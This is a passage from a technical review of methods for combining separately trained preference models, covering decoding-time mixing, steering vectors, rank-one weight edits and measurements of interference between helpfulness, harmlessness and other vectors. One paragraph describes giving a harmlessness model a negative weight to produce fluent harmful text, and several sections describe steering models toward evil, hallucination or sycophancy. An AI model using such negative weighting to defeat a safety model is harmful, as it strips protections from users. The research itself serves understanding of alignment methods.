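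The two rules differ much more when one model gives a response almost no probability. Suppose a helpfulness model gives a dangerous answer a probability of 0.9, a harmlessness model gives it 0.0001, and both give the remaining probability to a refusal. Averaging the probabilities would produce the dangerous answer 45% of the time, and the product about 3% of the time.

The result depends on the KL penalty, as Shi and colleagues illustrate with an example that has no penalty. Answer A scores 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, and B scores the reverse. Of two other answers, C and D, one scores ½ on both rewards and the other scores 0 on both. The best compromise is whichever scores ½. But without a penalty, one trained model always answers A and the other always answers B, so their outputs don't show which of C and D is better. The penalty keeps some probability on every answer, and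 that probability reflects the answer's reward. Without the penalty, any method that uses only the trained models has the same problem, including averaging their weights.

Real models are never exactly optimal, and Shi and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is at most 2e^C·L, where L is the largest error in any model's log-probability for a response and C is an upper bound on the models' KL divergence from the reference. This guarantee may be weak in practice because errors in log-probability can add up over a response of several hundred tokens.

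### From whole responses to single words

The formula applies to whole responses, and nobody can compute the product for every possible response, so Shi and colleagues apply it token by token. For each possible next token, they raise each model's probability to that model's preference weight and multiply the results. They then choose the token with the highest product. This is equivalent to taking a weighted sum of the models' logits, the raw scores that each model turns into probabilities.

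The shortcut can miss the best whole response because a token with high probability under both models may lead to text where their probabilities differ sharply. Suppose both models begin a two-word response with "Try" 60% of the time and "Sorry" 40% of the time. After "Try", one model gives two possible second words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9. After "Sorry", both models give the same second word a probability of 1. With equal weights, each "Try" response scores 0.6 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.18, and the "Sorry" response scores 0.4. The best whole response therefore starts with "Sorry", but the token-by-token rule chooses "Try" and can't go back. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their algorithm can keep several partial responses at once, which makes such mistakes less likely.

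Multi-objective decoding also takes more computation than a merged model, because every single-preference model has to run for every token. Three preferences take about three times as much computation, and all three models must be in memory. Shi and colleagues reduce the memory by using LoRA adapters that share one base model, or by spreading the models over several machines. However, the preference weights enter only at the last step, so users with different wishes can share the same loaded models.

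### How it compares with rewarded soups

Shi and colleagues used PPO to train three LLaMA-2 7B models, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. They then combined the models in two ways, by multi-objective decoding and by rewarded soups, using the same weights for both. The table shows the total reward, weighted by the user's preferences, for seven of the ten mixed settings. The last column shows the total reward for the best single-preference model alone, calculated from the three original models' scores.

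| Weights for helpfulness, harmlessness, humour | Multi-objective decoding | Rewarded soups | Best single-preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.19 | 1.27 | 1.37 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| One third each | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.27 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.18 | 1.35 |

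Multi-objective decoding beat rewarded soups at seven of the ten settings. Shi and colleagues emphasise its 12.8% lead at equal weights, a difference of 0.05 points. Rewarded soups won at the other three settings, all of which had a helpfulness weight of at least 0.4.

But the best single-preference model beat both methods at all ten settings. At equal weights, for instance, the humour model alone scored 0.66. This doesn't contradict the derivation, because the product is optimal for reward minus the KL penalty, and these scores leave the penalty out. The humour model may have scored higher by moving much further from the reference model.

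In a second test, Shi and colleagues combined three versions of Mistral-7B, trained with DPO for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, and averaged each method's scores over five qualities. Multi-objective decoding scored 59.5, rewarded soups 57.8 and the best single model 59.0. When three other penalties replaced KL, multi-objective decoding beat rewarded soups each time but beat the best single model only once. It was also slightly worse than MODPO, which retrains for every balance, at balancing helpfulness and safety.

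Shi and colleagues also prove that averaging weights has no general guarantee under the KL penalty, by constructing a case in which no weighted average of the models is optimal. Averaging weights is equivalent to multiplying outputs if training changes only a final linear layer, because averaging that layer's weights also averages the logits. When training changes other layers, models with identical outputs can give very different results once their weights are averaged with another model's. For example, an attention layer multiplies two of its matrices, Q and K, so reversing the sign of both leaves the outputs unchanged. Averaging the reversed model with one similar to the original would nearly cancel those matrices, while multiplying the two models' outputs would work as before. Fine-tuning from a shared base model is unlikely to flip signs like this, so the example matters more for theory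 than for everyday merging.

Combining outputs also tolerates more extreme weights than averaging parameters does. Shi and colleagues gave a helpfulness model a weight of 5 and a harmlessness model a weight of −4. Multi-objective decoding still produced readable, and very harmful, text. The model with averaged parameters just repeated one word, as it had at weights of 3 and −2. Anyone with access to a harmlessness model's output probabilities can therefore give that model a negative weight to produce harmful text, without training a harmful model.

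Another practical advantage is that the models need only share a tokenizer, the part that splits text into tokens. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter assistants, although the derivation doesn't strictly cover models with different references. With a weight of 0.75 on the coding model, the combination scored 45.1 on a coding test and 44 on school mathematics, compared with 41.7 and 33 for the coding model alone. With equal weights, its coding score fell to 22.0, lower than that of any of the three models. The formula doesn't determine which weights suit a benchmark.

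### Opposite prompts instead of opposite models

In *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, Fu, Hou and colleagues (2025) replace the separately trained models with a single model, which they give two prompts for each preference. The expert prompt encourages the preferred quality, and the adversarial prompt discourages it.

To write the prompts, they sample responses to a few questions and score them with a reward model. They then show the model its best responses as examples to get better ones, and do the same with its worst responses to get worse ones. The gap between best and worst stops growing after about three rounds. A stronger model such as GPT-4 then reads the best and worst responses and writes an instruction to encourage each kind.

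While answering a user, the model computes its next-token probabilities under every prompt. The new probability of token t is then

$$p(t)\;\propto\;\sum_i w_i\,\frac{\pi(t\mid x,z_i^+)}{\pi(t\mid x,z_i^-)}$$

where z_i⁺ is the expert prompt for preference i and z_i⁻ the adversarial one, and the text written so far is part of the input throughout. Dividing one by the other removes whatever the prompts have in common, much as subtracting opposite models does. Since the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be huge, Fu and colleagues consider only tokens that are reasonably likely under the expert prompt.

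This formula adds the ratios, while multi-objective decoding multiplies them. Suppose a token is ten times as likely under the expert prompt for helpfulness as under the adversarial one, but only a tenth as likely for harmlessness. With equal weights, the sum is 5.05, while the product would be 1. A high ratio for one preference can therefore outweigh a low ratio for the other, which is a disadvantage if one of them is meant to prevent harm.

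The prompts gave mixed results compared with training. On Llama-2 7B after supervised fine-tuning, prompts for helpfulness raised the helpfulness score on one dataset from 1.35 to 1.79, while PPO raised it to 2.68. Prompts for harmlessness raised that score only from −0.55 to −0.50, while PPO raised it to 2.77. On a second dataset, the prompts raised harmlessness from −0.14 to 0.52, compared with 0.40 for PPO, but PPO still scored higher on helpfulness. Fu and colleagues found that changing the weights produced a range of compromises, and that removing the adversarial prompts made all of them worse. Adding the prompts to personalized soups also improved the soups' Pareto front.

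Adding a new preference requires only a reward model and two new prompts. But generating text takes more computation than with multi-objective decoding, because two preferences require four runs of the model for every token. Fu and colleagues tested only two small models and measured success with reward models, the same kind of scorer that guided the writing of the prompts.

### Steering vectors

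Inside a language model, each token has a list of several thousand numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds its own result to it. A steering vector is a direction that a developer adds to these numbers while the model runs. The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Write some prompts that call for a trait, such as formality, and others that call for its absence.
2. Let the model answer them, and discard answers that don't show the intended behaviour.
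3. Record the residual stream at one layer for every token of the remaining answers.
4. Average the records for each group and subtract one average from the other.

With h̄₊ and h̄₋ for the two averages, the vector s and its use at the chosen layer are

$$s=\bar h_{+}-\bar h_{-},\qquad h\leftarrow h+\alpha s$$

where α sets the strength. Making the vector requires no training, and adding it takes almost no extra computation. Each conversation can also have its own strengths while sharing one copy of the model. A steering vector would therefore be very convenient for combining preferences, if several of them worked well together.

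In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested steering vectors for 36 writing preferences on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Some vectors worked poorly even alone. Both models were easy to steer toward bullet points and a formal tone, but not toward rhyme or screenplay style. Vectors that worked on simple questions often lost much of their effect when the model had to write an email or a summary.

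Subbiah and colleagues then applied two vectors at once in several ways. In the table, the change in expression is how far the two traits' average score, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell compared with using each vector alone. They treated a coherence score below 75 as a sign of partly incoherent text.

| Method | Qwen: change in expression | Qwen: coherence | Llama: change in expression | Llama: coherence |
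|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, after removing the overlap | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Each vector at a different layer | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average, at tuned strengths | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average, at equal lengths, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Average, at equal lengths, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method weakened the traits by at least 15 points, and the methods that kept the text coherent often weakened them most. With four vectors, most methods showed no trace of the desired traits or did worse, even though the benchmark groups compatible preferences.

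Part of this decline probably comes from the vectors' strengths rather than from a clash between traits. Subbiah and colleagues had tuned each vector to be as strong as possible while the text stayed coherent, so two at full strength could easily be too much. Averaging can instead leave each vector too weak. The equal-length methods kept the total strength fixed, so each of four vectors got half the strength that each of two did. Subbiah and colleagues suggest raising the total as vectors are added, but that requires retuning for every new combination. Removing the overlap between two vectors should help if shared directions cause the decline, but it did not prevent the losses.

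### Two good vectors with an unrelated sum

Adding steering vectors relies on the assumption that a model represents each concept as a direction, so that the sum of two vectors represents both concepts and a longer vector represents more of the same concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) constructed counterexamples to both parts of this assumption. Two vectors each steered a language model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards a third, unrelated task. A single vector steered the model towards four different tasks at four different strengths.

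Hewitt found these vectors by using gradient descent to search for directions with the desired effects. A critic could object that such vectors are artificial and that the usual differences between averages would behave better. Hewitt answers that averages over thousands of dimensions are odd too, that trained vectors steer better, and that anyone who relies on the distinction should define what makes a vector natural.

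The answer is a fair challenge, but the experiments don't show how often ordinary vectors fail in this way. Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly. Still, the result means that a developer who has checked two vectors separately, each at one strength, can't assume that their sum is safe or that a higher strength will only intensify the effect.

### Turning a steering vector into a weight edit

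Activations and weights are closely connected, because a layer's weights determine what it adds to the residual stream. If a layer receives an input h and has the weight matrix W, it adds Wh. Now add to W a matrix saᵀ, where a has one number for each entry in h. The layer then adds an extra

$$(s\,a^\top)h=(a\cdot h)\,s$$

This is the steering vector s, scaled by an amount that depends on the input. The matrix saᵀ is a rank-one edit, meaning all its columns are multiples of s.

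A widely discussed experiment from November 2026 used an edit of this kind. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to improve the mathematics of the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B without training it. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights and raised the model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 7.9% to 48.1%. The small model had been getting stuck in loops. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) explains that Astra found a "loop direction" by taking the difference between the residual stream on looping texts and on productive ones, then edited two layers to push the residual stream the other way. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the edit is equivalent to activation steering whose strength varies with the current activations.

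Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) turned the connection into a general method in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*. Despite the name, the method involves no fine-tuned model. It makes a steering vector in the usual way, scales it to length one, and edits the chosen weight matrices:

$$\Delta W=\bar s\,\Big(\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(\mu^\top v_i)\,\sigma_i v_i\Big)^{\!\top},\qquad W\leftarrow W+\eta\,\Delta W$$

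- s̄ is the steering vector at length one.
- v_i and σ_i come from the singular value decomposition of W, a standard way of splitting a matrix into simple parts. Each v_i is a direction in the layer's input, and σ_i measures how strongly the layer responds to it.
- μ is the layer's average input on the texts behind the steering vector.
- η is the coefficient.

The signs make every term in the sum push the average input in the intended direction. Suppose a layer has two input directions, (1, 0) with σ = 3 and (0, 1) with σ = 1, and an average input of (2, −1). The sum is then (3, −1). At η = 1, the edit adds 3 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 7 times s̄ for the average input, but only 3 times s̄ for the input (1, 0). For the input (−2, 1), it adds −7 times s̄, which steers the wrong way. The method therefore guarantees the direction only on average.

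The edit also has the same Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) as W, so the coefficient gives the size of the change relative to the layer's existing weights. If two edits use the same μ, adding them gives exactly the same result as combining their steering vectors first. Perin and colleagues estimate μ separately for each trait, so this holds only approximately in their experiments.

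### Scores against fine-tuned vectors

Perin and colleagues tested three unwanted traits on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B: evil, hallucination and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). They compared their edits with ordinary steering and with two methods that need fine-tuning, the plain task vector and a method from *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*. The latter subtracts a model fine-tuned for the opposite behaviour, as a preference vector does.

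For each method, Perin and colleagues chose the setting that increased a trait the most while keeping answers coherent. They then reversed its sign to suppress the trait in a model prompted to show it. An AI judge scored the traits from 0 to 100. MMLU tests general knowledge and GSM8K tests school mathematics, and both scores are percentages. The figures below are averages over the two models and three traits.

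| Method | Trait increased | MMLU | GSM8K | Trait suppressed | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 6.1 | 70.0 | 77.8 | 83.3 | 70.0 | 77.8 |
| Ordinary steering | 54.6 | 69.6 | 75.0 | 42.3 | 69.7 | 76.1 |
| Training-free edit | 84.7 | 69.8 | 75.9 | 3.4 | 69.7 | 76.9 |
| Fine-tuned task vector | 81.4 | 68.6 | 74.1 | 22.6 | 69.5 | 77.4 |
| Difference of opposite fine-tuned models | 88.9 | 69.0 | 65.4 | 5.9 | 69.1 | 54.3 |

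The training-free edits did about as well as the fine-tuned vectors overall but were weaker at inducing evil, scoring 63 on Llama compared with 96 for the fine-tuned task vector. They preserved knowledge and mathematics better than subtracting opposite models did. Subtraction controlled the traits strongly but sometimes destroyed mathematical ability. GSM8K accuracy fell to 0.3% when Perin and colleagues used it to suppress hallucination in Llama. They chose the coefficients for their effect on the traits, so a smaller coefficient might have avoided that collapse.

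The gap between ordinary steering and the training-free edits is surprising, since both use the same directions. It persisted when Perin and colleagues applied both at the same layer over a range of strengths. This may be because steering adds the same amount at every token, while the edit adds an amount that depends on the input. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* likewise reports that editing weights often generalises further than steering activations. On standard tests outside the original setting, the edits nearly always moved scores in the right direction, but only by a few points. For example, suppressing hallucination raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 37.6% to 39.2%.

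### Several traits at once

Perin and colleagues also tried to suppress all three traits at once by adding together the edits for each trait. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B (lower trait scores are better).

| Method | Evil | Hallucination | Sycophancy | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 95.4 | 97.5 | 92.1 | 68.3 | 77.1 |
| Ordinary steering | 17.1 | 56.2 | 28.3 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
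| Training-free edits | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 68.4 | 79.2 |
| Fine-tuned task vectors | 0.3 | 44.7 | 6.2 | 59.6 | 32.9 |
| Differences of opposite fine-tuned models | 0.0 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 61.4 | 1.5 |

The training-free edits combined almost without loss, and together they reduced sycophancy much further than the sycophancy edit alone, which had left it at 14.6. Fine-tuned task vectors combined badly. Their hallucination score rose from 26.0 with one vector to 44.7 with all three, and GSM8K accuracy fell by more than half. On Qwen, the combined training-free edits suppressed the traits just as well, but GSM8K accuracy dropped from 78.5% to 69.6%.

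These results look far better than those of Subbiah and colleagues, but the traits were also easier to combine. Suppressing hallucination alone lowered Llama's score for evil from 95.4 to 26.2 and its score for sycophancy from 92.1 to 50.6. The three edits largely push the model in the same direction, away from bad behaviour that the prompt demanded. Perin and colleagues did not test any combination with a conflict like the one between helpfulness and harmlessness.

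## Do separately trained preferences interfere when added?

Helpfulness and harmlessness are a harder test than Perin and colleagues' three traits because they sometimes conflict. Judging the evidence on them requires a precise definition of when one vector interferes with another.

### What non-interference requires

Let S be a score for some behaviour, such as helpfulness on a fixed set of prompts. Let u be the helpfulness vector and v the harmlessness vector, with coefficients a and b. If the changes to the base model θ₀ are small, the score is approximately

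$$S(\theta_0+au+bv)\approx S(\theta_0)+a\,g\cdot u+b\,g\cdot v+\tfrac12a^2\,u^\top Hu+\tfrac12b^2\,v^\top Hv+ab\,u^\top Hv$$

Here g is the gradient of S, which lists how fast the score changes with each weight. H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how those rates change as the weights change.

The harmlessness vector can change the helpfulness score directly, through b g·v and a correction, ½b²vᵀHv, that matters less when b is small. It can also change the helpfulness vector's effect on that score, through the interaction term ab uᵀHv. Without interference, both g·v and uᵀHv would be close to zero. Neither term contains the angle between u and v, which many papers report.

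The angle between two preference vectors can be misleading about whether they interfere. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, with the base model at (0, 0) and a score of S = x − xy. The vector u = (1, 0) raises the score to 1, and v = (0, 1) alone leaves it at 0. The vectors are perpendicular, but adding both gives 1 − 1 = 0, so v cancels the gain from u. Vectors that are not perpendicular can also combine without interfering. If S = x, u = (1, 1) and v = (0, 1), the vectors are 45 degrees apart, but v has no effect on the score with or without u.

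A right angle between u and v is enough to prevent interference only in special cases. It makes g·v zero if u points along the gradient, and it makes uᵀHv zero if the score curves equally in every direction. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly after thousands of training steps.

Researchers disagree about how much the angle matters in practice. Ilharco and colleagues suggested that adding task vectors works because they are nearly at right angles, but *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that they never tested this as a condition. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) describes two later studies that disagree. In one, raising the cosine between vectors while keeping each model's own performance fixed made the merged model collapse. In the other, the cosine was only weakly related to the benefit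 of merging, and vectors with a small cosine could still overlap heavily in their most important directions. Chance alone would also produce near-right angles, since two random vectors with a million entries typically have a cosine within about 0.001 of zero.

### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, defined non-interference for a model's outputs instead of a score. A model f is weight-disentangled if each task vector changes its outputs only on that task's own inputs:

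$$f\Big(x;\theta_0+\sum_s\eta_s\tau_s\Big)=\begin{cases}f(x;\theta_0+\eta_t\tau_t)&\text{if }x\text{ belongs to task }t\\ f(x;\theta_0)&\text{if }x\text{ belongs to no task}\end{cases}$$

Interference between two tasks can be measured by counting how many predictions on each task's inputs change when the other task's vector is added. In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, few predictions changed near the pre-trained weights, but more changed when both vectors had coefficients above 1. Preference vectors may already be in that range at their default coefficient of 1, because they are probably 1.7 to 1.85 times as long as ordinary task vectors. However, DPO makes small changes, so the limit for CLIP may not apply.

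Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also tested a way to remove the interaction term. They fine-tuned a linear approximation of the network around its pre-trained weights. Its outputs are linear in the weights, so the second derivatives are zero and the vectors cannot interact. With eight image tasks combined, one CLIP model kept 85.4% of the specialists' accuracy, compared with 76.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. The largest model kept 93.5%, compared with 88.8%. In both models, linear training removed about two-fifths of the accuracy loss. The rest presumably came from the vectors' direct effects on one another's tasks.

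The definition of disentanglement assumes that tasks have separate inputs, which is reasonable for traffic signs and satellite pictures. But helpfulness and harmlessness apply to the same prompts. When a user asks how to break into a government database, both vectors should affect the answer, so a model that combined them well would not meet the definition.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* avoids the problem by treating the prompt and its ordered pair of answers as one input, so each input belongs to the dataset its label came from. This formally satisfies the definition, but at inference the model receives only the prompt.

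The paper then measures the direct effect, g·v, with S defined as the margin by which a model favours the preferred answer. In GPT-2 Small, the average effect of a helpfulness vector on harmlessness pairs was 0.258 with DPO and 9.12 with supervised fine-tuning, a 35-fold difference. In GPT-2 Medium, the figures were 0.191 and 3.22. The proposed explanation for the smaller effect with DPO is that the two answers in a pair share many words, whose gradients cancel when DPO compares them. In models from GPT-2 to Gemma-2-9B, over 90% of the entries in a typical DPO gradient were close to zero, compared with 4% to 20% for supervised fine-tuning.

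The 35-fold figure probably overstates DPO's advantage. The DPO quantity includes the factor β and the supervised fine-tuning quantity doesn't, so a β of 0.1, a common choice, would by itself create a tenfold difference. The paper also uses a measure that avoids this problem, the overlap between the 1% of weights with the largest average gradients for each preference. In GPT-2 Small, this overlap was 54.9% with supervised fine-tuning and 18.9% with DPO, which supports a real but smaller advantage. The analysis also leaves out the interaction term, because it treats the margin as linear in the weights.

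### When the tasks agree and when they conflict

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, proved conditions for adding two task vectors in a one-layer Transformer that sorts inputs into two classes. The conditions depend on the correlation κ between the tasks. It is positive if learning one task helps with the other, zero if the tasks are unrelated, and negative if they conflict. With the first vector at full strength, the merged model can do both unrelated or positively correlated tasks if the second vector's coefficient is at least

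$$\eta\ge 1-\kappa+\text{a small constant}$$

If κ is 0.6, for example, the second vector needs a coefficient of only a little over 0.4, because the first vector already produces part of the second's effect. The theorem gives no such guarantee for conflicting tasks.

Li and colleagues illustrated the difference with a network that had to sort coloured digits into odd and even. They changed how colour related to the answer in two datasets, then searched for the best coefficient for the second vector. The last two columns show the accuracy lost, in percentage points, compared with a model fine-tuned for that task alone.

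| Relation between the tasks | Best coefficient | Loss on first task | Loss on second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Unrelated | 1.4 | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| Conflicting | 0.6 | 16.7 | 33.7 |

Liang and colleagues cite this theory to explain why helpfulness and harmlessness interfered little with each other in their experiments. They measured cosines of 0.38, 0.40 and 0.34 between the two preference vectors on their three models (angles of 67 to 70 degrees) and took this to mean that the preferences partly agree. Some overlap is expected because both vectors come from the same pairs of answers, so wherever the two labels agree, both DPO runs train on an identical example.

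But whether these preferences agree depends on the prompt. In the PKU-SafeRLHF examples, they agreed on the question about bribing an official and conflicted on the one about breaking into a database. A correlation averaged over many prompts can be positive even if the preferences conflict on the prompts where safety matters most.

### Measuring the interaction directly

Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, estimated the interaction from the model's outputs. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models separately on mathematics, code, general instructions and safe answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, then added pairs of task vectors at a grid of coefficients. For every prompt, they predicted the merged model's logits for the next token from three simpler models:

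$$\ell_{\text{predicted}}=\ell_{a,0}+\ell_{0,b}-\ell_{0,0}$$

The subscripts are the coefficients of the two vectors. Any gap between this prediction and the actual merged model is interaction, because the prediction already includes the effect of each vector alone at its coefficient. Zhu and colleagues reported the gap as a percentage of how far the merged model had moved from the base model.

On code prompts, the interaction between the code and safety vectors was 8.5%, compared with 2.5% between code and mathematics and at most 0.5% between code and a random vector of the same length. The interaction between code and safety exceeded that between code and mathematics by 6.0 points on code prompts and 7.6 points on general instructions, but by only 0.1 points on mathematics prompts. Zhu and colleagues also tried to predict the interaction for new pairs from the weights and the training data,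 but these predictions failed.

The gap between the two pairings also depended on the prompt format. It was 6.9 points on a set of public code prompts, 0.3 when the same prompts appeared in the template used for fine-tuning, and 12.5 in a chat template that the fine-tuned models had never seen. Zhu and colleagues explain that the training template greatly increases each vector's own effect, so the interaction makes up a smaller share of the total change. A developer who always uses the training template should therefore see less interference, but tests in that template could miss interference that appears in other formats.

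A related experiment casts further doubt on right angles as a safeguard against interference. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), researchers altered a merged model's activations to bring its outputs closer to the additive prediction. They expected alterations at right angles to the useful one to do almost nothing, but these moved the outputs further from that prediction in all three training runs.

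Neither study added two preference vectors. The safety vector came from supervised fine-tuning, and the main measure covers only the first token of an answer. The measure is also unsigned, so an interaction that improved the answer would count as interference.

### Four preferences in one model

The best evidence on preference vectors comes from two that Liang and colleagues added to their original pair. The psychological counselling vector favours supportive, emotionally aware answers, and the honesty vector favours admitting uncertainty over guessing. The table gives reward-model scores for Llama-3.2-3B.

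| Vectors added to the base model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Counselling | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | −2.27 | −4.57 | −1.58 |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness | 1.39 | 3.59 | −1.92 | −1.17 |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness, counselling | 1.04 | 2.91 | 6.49 | −1.86 |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty | 2.27 | 3.37 | −2.60 | 0.35 |
| All four | 1.01 | 2.67 | 6.10 | −0.07 |

With all four vectors added, the model beats the base model on every score, even though the vectors were trained separately. But the vectors do interfere with each other. Adding counselling to helpfulness and harmlessness lowered the other three scores, and honesty fell to −1.86, below the base model's −1.58. Adding honesty instead raised helpfulness by 0.88 but lowered harmlessness and counselling.

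The table also lets us separate direct effects from interaction, which Liang and colleagues don't do. Adding counselling to the original pair lowered helpfulness by 0.35, and adding honesty raised it by 0.88. If these effects added up, the model with all four vectors would score 1.92 for helpfulness. The same calculation predicts each of the other scores.

| Score | Predicted with all four | Actual with all four | Difference |
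|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.92 | 1.01 | −0.91 |
| Harmlessness | 2.69 | 2.67 | −0.02 |
| Counselling | 5.81 | 6.10 | +0.29 |
| Honesty | −0.34 | −0.07 | +0.27 |

Harmlessness fell by almost exactly the sum of the two direct effects, which shows no sign of interaction. The interaction was large for helpfulness, where the honesty vector's whole benefit disappeared once the counselling vector was present. Most of these results come from a single training run, so the smaller differences could easily be noise, but the 0.91-point difference is most of the 1.14 points that the original pair had gained over the base model.

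Liang and colleagues used a different measure, subspace task interference, which is calculated from the weights alone. It measures how much the main input and output directions of different vectors overlap within a layer. It was 0.41 for helpfulness and harmlessness, 1.08 with counselling added, 1.16 with honesty added instead, and 2.33 with all four. Liang and colleagues interpreted the rise as growing interference.

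Much of that rise probably comes from the number of pairs, since two vectors form one pair, three form three and four form six. Divided by the number of pairs, the measure stays between 0.36 and 0.41, so the later vectors overlap with the others about as much as the first two overlap with each other. The measure also doesn't show which combinations do harm. It is higher when honesty is added than when counselling is added, although honesty raised helpfulness and counselling lowered every other score. *Model Merging* (2026), a book-length account of merging algorithms, reports that reducing this kind of overlap went with higher accuracy for combinations of 8, 14 and 20 image tasks. Overlap may do more harm between unrelated tasks than between preferences that partly agree.

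### Reversing one value and chaining two

In *Geometry of Values*, Agarwal and Choudhury (2026) asked whether a model's moral priorities can be edited in the same way. They had GPT-4o write 12,000 dilemmas about honesty, justice and autonomy (respecting other people's choices). Each dilemma sets two of these values against each other and offers one answer for each, so the correct answer depends on which value the model should put first. In one dilemma, a teenager learns that a younger sibling is lying about homework and must decide whether to tell their parents. An automatic check proposed edits to about a third of the dilemmas, and volunteers wrote 60 more as a separate test.

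Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters chose almost at random and usually picked whichever answer came first. After supervised fine-tuning with LoRA on one priority, such as honesty over justice, they were over 98% accurate on the generated dilemmas and over 90% accurate on the human-written ones. Training with DPO instead worked about as well.

Agarwal and Choudhury then tried to reverse the priority without further training. When they subtracted the task vector for honesty over justice from the base model, it produced garbage. The base model had not been able to follow the required format, a bare "A" or "B", so fine-tuning had taught it the format along with the priority. Subtracting the vector reversed both. They fixed this in three steps:

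1. They took two models trained on opposite priorities, such as justice over autonomy and autonomy over justice, and averaged their task vectors. The priorities largely cancel, leaving a vector i for following the instructions. This is the shared part that subtracting opposite models removes.
2. From the task vector τ for honesty over justice, they removed the part that points along i:

$$p=\tau-\frac{\tau\cdot i}{\lVert i\rVert^2}\,i$$

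3. They added the instruction vector to the base model and subtracted what remained of the priority, using two coefficients γ₁ and γ₂ that they tuned on held-out dilemmas:

$$\theta_{\text{reversed}}=\theta_0+\gamma_1 i-\gamma_2 p$$

Suppose τ = (2, 3) and i = (0, 2). Then p = (2, 0), and with both coefficients at 0.5 the change to the base model is (−1, 1). This reverses the priority and keeps the format. Subtracting τ directly would give (−2, −3), which reverses both.

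On the larger model, the repaired method kept at least 97% of the accuracy of direct fine-tuning for all three pairs of values in English, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. In Hindi it did so for two pairs, but kept only 85% for honesty and justice. The smaller model kept at least 93% for justice and autonomy and at least 80% for the other pairs. These percentages slightly overstate the method's success because each question has only two answers. Guessing would achieve about 51% of the accuracy of direct fine-tuning, so a model that keeps 80% has lost around two-fifths of its advantage over chance. Reversing a priority is also easier here than in open conversation, because a model that gets every answer wrong has fully reversed it.

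If a model puts honesty above justice and justice above autonomy, it should also put honesty above autonomy. Agarwal and Choudhury tested whether adding preference vectors produces this kind of implied preference. They added the vectors for A over B and B over C, searched widely for good coefficients, and tested the combined vector on dilemmas between A and C. It did little better than chance, which they attribute to the preference vectors being more than 80 degrees apart.

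The angle suggests that the models learned something more like two separate rules, one for each kind of dilemma, than parts of a single ranking. If a model had one direction in its weights for the importance of each value, honesty over justice would be (1, −1, 0) and justice over autonomy would be (0, 1, −1). Their sum, (1, 0, −1), would be honesty over autonomy, as intended, but the two vectors would be 120 degrees apart. The actual vectors are close to 90 degrees apart.

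Dilemmas between honesty and autonomy were in neither training set, so if the vectors were perfectly disentangled, the merged model would answer them like the base model, which chose almost at random. The failure is therefore not evidence of interference. A direct test would check whether the merged model still put honesty above justice and justice above autonomy, but the paper doesn't report that.

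### Repairs: TIES, DARE and task singular vectors

Several merging methods try to remove conflicts between vectors before adding them. *TIES-Merging* (2023) works on one weight at a time, in three steps. Take two vectors with four entries each:

| Step | First vector | Second vector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (6, −5, 1, 4) | (2, 3, 5, −1) | |
| Trim: keep the three largest entries of each | (6, −5, 0, 4) | (2, 3, 5, 0) | |
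| Elect a sign: take the sign of each column's total | | | (+, −, +, +) |
| Merge: average the non-zero entries with that sign | | | (4, −5, 5, 4) |

In the second column, the vectors disagree, so TIES keeps the larger entry, −5, and discards the 3. Plain addition would have given −2.

The disagreement might be noise, in which case discarding the smaller entry is sensible. But with preferences, it might reflect a real conflict between them, and TIES then keeps whichever vector's entry is larger at that weight.

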